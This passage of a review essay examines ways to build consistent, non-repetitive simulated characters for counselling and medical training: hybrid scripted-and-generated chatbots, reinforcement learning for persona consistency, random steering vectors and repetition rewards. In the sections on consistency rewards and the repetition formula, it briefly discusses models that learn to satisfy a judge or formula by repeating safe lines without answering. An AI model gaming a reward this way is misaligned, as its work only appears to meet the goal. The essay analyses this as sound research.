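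The experiment also had no version that used a language model without rules, so it shows that adding a model to the rules helped, but not that the rules were still worth having. People already build counselling agents without rules, so this comparison would be practical. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025) describes one for smokers, designed with clinicians. It describes structured replies as keeping a chatbot to the counselling method but lacking flexibility.

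Al Owayyed and colleagues also didn't measure whether the child stayed consistent with its scenario and its earlier answers, or whether trainees learned more. They conclude that the hybrid "maintained pedagogical control", but this follows from the design of the rules, not from any measurement of the conversations.

The study also did not count repetition, although complaints about it had prompted the project. Denga points out that repetition would only become obvious over several sessions. Only one participant commented that the original seemed to be answering from a "predetermined library".

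### Jim and Daisy

The thesis prints one conversation with each version, and the child repeats itself in both. Jim, the original version, answers sympathy with "thanks :(" twice in a row. When the trainee asks how they should solve the problem, he sends only a smile. Later, when the trainee says he doesn't deserve to be bullied, Jim explains again that it all started when he scored a goal.

Daisy, the hybrid, says she doesn't want to go to school. The trainee asks why and gets a row of sad faces, then asks again and gets another. The stored answers for that moment were probably sad faces too, so a model told to write something similar could produce little else.

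Daisy did better when the trainee asked when the bullying had started and how often it happened. She replied that it began at the start of the school year and happened almost every day. The writing model receives the whole message, so it can answer both questions even if the recogniser has identified only one. But if the rules supplied only the date, the model must have made up the frequency. A model asked only to write the words may therefore choose some of the content.

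Two conversations are too few to show how often any of this happens.

A conversation with a fixed order can feel scripted even when a model writes the sentences. Some people who used the stress chatbot in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* sensed a predetermined flow, and one called it "not human". Another felt the chatbot wanted to ask certain questions instead of having a conversation. Others found that the same structure helped them see their problem differently, so a designer can't simply remove it.

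### HyLECA

Lilobot's hybrid writes a new sentence for every reply. *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World* (Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes a design for health counselling chatbots that chooses between approved sentences and new ones.

In this design, experts divide the conversation into stages and write questions, follow-ups and reflections for each. A reflection restates what the person has said, often with the feeling behind it. At each turn, a search finds the approved lines from the current stage that best match the conversation. Three language models write alternatives, with those lines in their prompts as a guide to style. A filter removes harmful alternatives, and another model ranks the rest together with the approved lines and picks one. Rules can also block the alternatives, for example at the end of a stage, where a prepared sentence has to lead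 into the next stage.

Some earlier remedies were simpler. Başar and colleagues mention an HIV counselling chatbot that avoided repetition by sometimes skipping its best-matching answer at random, which presumably meant giving a worse one.

The design became HyLECA, an open-source framework (Başar, Balaji and colleagues, 2023) that researchers have used for chatbots about smoking and sexual health. Those experiments relied mainly on the scripted parts, according to *Findings from the Employing Large Language Models in Hybrid Task-oriented Chatbots*, a conference abstract from the same team. Researchers can therefore learn little from the users' experiences about mixing scripted and generated lines.

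The team tested generated lines afterwards, without live users. In *To What Extent Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Substantial Reflections* (2024), they took 188 excerpts from conversations with the two scripted chatbots and had GPT-4 and two open models write a reflection for each. Then 120 people rated these and the scripted reflection on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 beat the script on every measure:

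- by 0.84 points for being specific to what the person had said
- by 0.77 for being appropriate
- by 0.55 for sounding natural
- by 0.52 for being likely to keep the person engaged.

The large gain in specificity makes sense because an expert writing a line in advance has to keep it general. When one smoker saw nothing bad about continuing to smoke, the scripted chatbot replied, "OK, I'll remember that. Thanks for helping me learn!"

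GPT-4 also made mistakes. It asked the smoker questions, although the prompt forbade them. In another excerpt, a user said "my presentation urge" had helped them quit, and GPT-4 praised their pride and their desire to present a healthy version of themselves, which the raters found inappropriate. The raters were happier with a reply that said not spending money on cigarettes "would cost significantly less overall", so they may have overlooked some muddled sentences.

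*How Well Can Large Language Models Reflect* (Başar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test by comparing models with human therapists. The 184 raters found the best generated reflections comparable to the therapists' own, but a closer look at the content showed significant problems. Instructions about the counselling method shortened GPT-4's reflections from an average of 39 words to 22, the same as the therapists' average.

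Both studies tested single replies, so they can't show whether GPT-4 would become repetitive over a whole session. The raters also weren't trying to quit smoking. Even so, the 2024 results support using a model to extend a script, and Başar and colleagues recommend this as long as somebody reviews every generated reflection before a chatbot uses it.

### Keeping the meaning

Such a review is the safest way to reword approved answers, but it doesn't catch everything. A psychologist checked the questions for Marie, the animated interviewer, and some of them still changed the subject slightly. The reviewed versions also run out eventually.

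Rewording during the conversation avoids this but needs an automatic check, which Lilobot doesn't have. The model is prompted to write something similar to the stored answers, and its output goes straight to the trainee. The 2022 design behind HyLECA has a filter for harmful content and a ranking for how well a line fits the conversation, but neither compares the meaning of a new line with an approved one. If Mrs Hale wrongly said that her pain started last week, neither would catch the error, because the sentence would be harmless, fluent and relevant.

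A designer could add a second model that compares each new line with the approved answer and substitutes the approved wording if they differ. Suppose that the writing model changes the meaning in 2% of replies, and that the checker catches 90% of those changes but also rejects 5% of the good replies. Only 0.2% of replies would then reach the student with a changed meaning. The stored wording would appear in

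0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or about 7% of replies, which is roughly twice in an interview of 27 questions. That is much less repetitive than using it every time. These rates are invented, so a designer would have to measure the real ones, and the checker would add to the waiting time.

### Mrs Hale as a hybrid

A hybrid Mrs Hale would have a program between the student and the model:

| The student says | The program recognises | The model receives | Mrs Hale might say |
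|---|---|---|---|
| What's the pain like? | Type of pain | Like a tight band | "Tight, doctor, as if I'd a band round me." |
| Is it worse at night? | Timing of pain | Began this morning, so no night yet | "I haven't had a night with it yet." |
| Do you get through a packet a day? | Smoking, first time | Deny it | "Not me, doctor." |
| Are you sure you don't smoke? | Smoking, second time | Admit to ten a day | "Well, perhaps ten a day." |
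| I feel faint. | Student unwell | Nothing | "Let's stop there. Please talk to your tutor." |
| Have you got any pets? | Nothing | Persona only | "Just the cat." |

The program now counts the questions about smoking, so the model can't miscount them. It also keeps any mention of the ten cigarettes out of the model's context until the second question. This works only if the designer removes that detail from the persona, which the bypass also uses. When the student feels faint, the program sends the fixed line itself, so no model can reword it.

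If the student later asks who looks after the cat, a model with no record of the conversation may have the character say she has never had one. The program could save each invented detail and include it in later prompts. It could also include her last few replies so that the model can avoid reusing their wording, but this would again give the model text to copy.

The designer also has to write the rules. Al Owayyed and colleagues say that a hybrid reduces the work of writing examples and alternative answers, but the designer still has to decide what the character believes, what changes its mind and what the trainee should learn. That might take an afternoon for a patient with three facts and one secret. A bullied child who slowly learns to trust a stranger needs far more rules, and each new scenario may need some of its own.

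## Can training replace the script?

Writing new rules for each scenario takes time, so some researchers instead try to train the model to keep to any persona from a description alone. Training has made models much more consistent and, in at least one case, less repetitive. But trained characters still need written facts, and rewarding consistency alone may teach them to repeat themselves.

### Consistency as a reward

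In reinforcement learning, a model writes a reply and receives a score, called the reward. Software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. In the multi-turn version, the model writes its side of a whole conversation and receives a reward for each reply.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters this way in three roles: a stranger in an online chat, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. Without training, simulated patients with depression tended to seem cured after a few exchanges. The training had four steps:

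1. Three small models produced about 39,000 lines of conversation in these roles.
2. Llama learned to predict the next line of these conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
3. Llama played the character in new conversations, while another model played the chat partner, teacher or therapist. A judge model rewarded each of the character's lines that fitted its persona.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusted Llama's parameters in small steps towards the lines that earned more, and the cycle repeated.

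The researchers compared the result with the untrained model, with supervised fine-tuning alone, and with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from stored replies labelled good or bad. The table gives the share of lines that fitted the persona in new conversations:

| | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 62% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
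| Student | 82% | 83% | 59% | 99% |
| Patient | 66% | 56% | 34% | 90% |

Reinforcement learning removed 95% of the chat partner's inconsistent lines, 97% of the student's and 72% of the patient's. For the chat partner, supervised fine-tuning did just as well. For the patient, the two simpler methods were worse than no training, perhaps because the example conversations contained many of the mistakes the researchers wanted to remove.

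The model trained to play a patient still became slightly less consistent in longer conversations, scoring 95% over 10 lines and 88% over 60. A larger model may not need this training for the easier roles. Without it, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 97% as a chat partner and 95% as a student, but only 64% as a patient.

The same judge model gave the rewards and the final scores, so Llama may have partly learned what this judge accepts. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of some of the trained models' lines also support the improvement, but they give no separate figures for these ratings. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites earlier research in which training a model on a judge's scores made it assign lower probability to real people's replies.

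### Why the safest answer may win

Abdulhai and colleagues didn't measure how varied the wording was, but they had a model rate ten post-training conversations per role for "strategy variety." The patient scored 50% and the other two roles about 70%. Without scores for the untrained model, we can't tell whether training helped or hurt.

Their reward did not discourage repetition. The judge received each line without the rest of the conversation, so it could not detect that a patient had just said the same thing or had ignored the question.

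In one printed example, Alex, a patient who attributes every success to luck, told the therapist about living "on borrowed time" and about a father who always worried. The judge marked both lines as inconsistent and accepted only the two that nearly restated the persona. In another, Deborah, who lives in West Virginia, used the same sentence about the parks of Duluth in three consecutive replies. The judge objected to the location but not to the repetition, so she could presumably have repeated a sentence about her own town and kept a perfect score.

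Suppose Mrs Hale's line about the tight band passes such a judge 99% of the time, and a reply with a new detail passes 90% of the time. Over 27 questions, repeating the line would earn an average total reward of 26.7, and giving new details would earn 24.3, so training would favour the line. A penalty of more than 0.09 for each repeat would give the new details a higher total reward.

This argument is about incentives, and the algorithm's small steps may stop a model from going that far, but there are signs of the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that, before any training, Llama's dialogue was more diverse than that of Mistral, another small model, but scored lower for consistency. When Kim and colleagues questioned a model trained with this method, it rarely contradicted itself but often failed to answer.

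*RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes a clearer case outside role play. A model trained to answer reviewers of scientific papers wrote repetitive, templated replies when it had no reward for variety, and those replies still scored well on other parts of the reward. Training for role play can also lack a separate reward for variety, as in *MOA* (2025), which rewards conversational skill, style and knowledge of the persona.

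### Steering a patient at random

Researchers can also change how a model behaves without changing its parameters. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Steering adds another list, the steering vector, to a layer's list to push the reply towards some quality, such as forgetfulness.

In *Beyond Prompt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used steering to simulate patients with impaired memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social understanding. For each impairment, GPT-5 wrote 1,000 contrasting pairs of examples. In one pair, a healthy patient remembers having oatmeal for breakfast, while the impaired patient isn't sure whether they had toast today or yesterday. The researchers used the average difference in the steered model's internal activity between the healthy and impaired examples as the steering vector.

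Earlier methods made symptoms more severe by making the vector stronger, but a strong vector can produce gibberish such as "Yeah, pill fridge fridge I I I". Zhang and colleagues instead fix the strength α and decide at random, for each token, whether to add the vector v to the activity h:

h′ = h + zαv

Here z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise, so a higher s means more severe symptoms. When s is 0.3, a 20-token reply gets about six pushes, which fall on different tokens in different random draws. The patient can therefore stumble in different places while the prompt keeps the name, age and history fixed.

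Without steering, the memory patient said that the pill organiser was in use when asked about it. At a steering strength of 0.5, the patient thought they had missed a few days, and at 0.9 they kept repeating the word "pill".

Steering may also change the details of a case. A patient with impaired attention, asked to rate back pain out of ten, said six or seven without steering, eight at a steering strength of 0.2, and three or four at 0.4. Random token sampling may explain some of this variation, but the inconsistency would be a serious fault in an exam.

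To test the method, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 play a therapist in conversations of ten turns. Judges then named up to two impairments they thought the patient had. People also rated authenticity and value for training, both out of five:

| Method and model | Model judge named the right impairment | People named the right impairment | Authenticity | Value for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, Qwen3-8B | 47% | 56% | 3.18 | 3.21 |
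| PATIENT-ψ, a detailed prompt, GPT-5 | 50% | 60% | 3.83 | 3.96 |
| Roleplay-doh, prompts built from feedback, GPT-5 | 58% | 68% | 3.78 | 3.72 |
| Ordinary steering, Qwen3-8B | 61% | 64% | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| Random steering, Qwen3-8B | 71% | 84% | 3.96 | 4.08 |

With random steering, a small model outperformed a much larger prompted model, though only narrowly on authenticity. Results were similar when people played the therapist. The human judges were five graduate students, so clinicians might rate the simulated patients differently.

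The method did best at controlling severity. A model judge shown mild, moderate and severe versions of a patient put all three in the right order 94% of the time with random steering, 77% with ordinary steering and 41% with a plain prompt. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. Human judges got the order right 92% of the time with random steering.

The randomness also seems to help mainly with severity. When Zhang and colleagues steered every token, the patients seemed just as authentic (4.04), but judges found it harder to rank them by severity. The study doesn't report whether random steering made replies less repetitive. Only one of the 20 items on the rating scale covered repetition, and the study gives no separate result for it.

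### Rewarding consistency and variety together

Reinforcement learning can penalise repetition directly. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Qwen3 models trained to play game characters for the Chinese company Kuaishou. The models learned from transcripts in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 25 characters in conversations with simulated players. But the Qwen models' replies tended to get longer as a conversation went on, and sometimes copied earlier lines word for word.

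The team then added reinforcement learning with three tests, for format, length and repetition. A reply had to pass all three to earn any reward. The repetition test compares each new sentence a with each sentence b from the character's earlier replies:

J(a, b) = character pairs in both sentences / character pairs in either sentence

A character pair is two neighbouring letters or symbols, ignoring spaces. The reply fails if J is above 0.4 for any two sentences.

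The table shows scores out of 100 for the model with 8 billion parameters, on the game's own characters and on a wider benchmark:

| | Game characters, before | Game characters, after | Wider benchmark, before | Wider benchmark, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the persona | 90.9 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Remembers earlier facts | 75.0 | 68.8 | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Avoids repeating sentences | 88.1 | 98.0 | 85.2 | 94.9 |

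Repetition fell sharply, and the model stayed in character. Memory may have worsened slightly, but those scores varied too much between runs to be sure. On the wider benchmark, the model also repeated itself less than MiniMax's M2-her, which scored 90.2. MiniMax advertises M2-her as rejecting "mediocre repetition and rigid patterns".

The repetition scores are less impressive than they look, because the benchmark uses nearly the same formula as the reward. A model can satisfy the formula without saying anything new. Suppose Mrs Hale has said, "It's like a tight band round my chest, doctor," and the student then asks about the night. If she replies, "There's a sort of tightness all round me, doctor," J is about 0.34, so the reply passes even though it doesn't answer the question.

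The formula can also fail a good reply. If she has said, "Right round my chest, doctor," and the student asks again, her reply "Round my chest, doctor, same as I told you" has a J of about 0.5 and fails. Wang and colleagues probably chose the threshold for Chinese dialogue, so the exact figures matter less than the kind of mistake.

A count of character pairs at least gives the same result every time. According to *CPO* (2025), a judge may give a role-play reply 0.8 and later give it 0.7 or 0.9, which makes it harder for the model to learn which replies are better.

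Other methods combine the two goals differently. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards variety only when a reply is good enough, because a model rewarded for variety alone can earn that reward with irrelevant or malformed text. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies quality by variety. Both methods compare several replies to one request, so they might make Mrs Hale's replies differ from student to student without stopping her from repeating herself to the same student.

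Multiplying the scores, or taking the lower one, prevents a high score from hiding a low one. A repeated line that scored 1 for consistency and 0 for variety would average 0.5, but its product and minimum would both be 0. Tsutsumi and Jinnai found some support for using the minimum. Their board-game lines selected by lowest score beat randomly chosen ones by almost a point, while those selected by some form of average ranged from 0.34 points below random choice to 0.42 above. However, they chose among finished lines and didn't train a model.

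### Training or a script?

Writing a prompt for Mrs Hale takes an afternoon. For each of their three roles, Abdulhai and colleagues needed two to three days on two high-end processors to produce and score the conversations. The reinforcement learning took about ten more hours on three to five processors. Training could be worthwhile for a company with hundreds of characters, but it hardly makes sense for a teacher who needs only one patient character.

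Training can also damage other skills. After learning to play characters, Kuaishou's model scored 12.5 on a test of using software tools, down from 24.8. The team restored the score by adding another stage of training, in which the original model learned from the trained one. Abdulhai and colleagues found almost no loss on a test of general instruction following.

A teacher can correct a wrong fact in the prompt, whether or not the model has had special training. A bad habit that comes from the training itself is harder to fix, because the teacher would need an engineer and more processor time. Roleplay-doh, one of the prompting methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, suits non-programmers better. An expert praises, criticises or rewrites the patient's replies, and the system turns this feedback into written principles. Its patients' impairments were harder to recognise than those of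 the steered patients, but a teacher could keep improving the patients without help.

Only a stored line lets an expert approve the exact words before a student sees them. With a trained or steered model, the designer can only test a sample. If n test replies contain no mistakes, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about

3/n

at 95% confidence. So 300 faultless replies rule out only rates above about 1%, and only for questions like the ones in the test.

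The strongest argument for training is that it might work for characters nobody has written rules for. Abdulhai and colleagues tested their models on existing personas, so their results provide little evidence about new ones. Kuaishou's reduction in repetition, however, held on the wider benchmark. Steering vectors worked across 100 patient profiles, but each impairment needs its own vector. The designer must also be able to change the model's internal activity, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.

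The benefit may also shrink as models improve. When Wang and colleagues repeated their training on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they couldn't obtain stable improvements. They attribute this to the model's already high consistency and to their ageing training data. Their character template still has a section for conditional rules, such as a special reaction when the player mentions a certain keyword.
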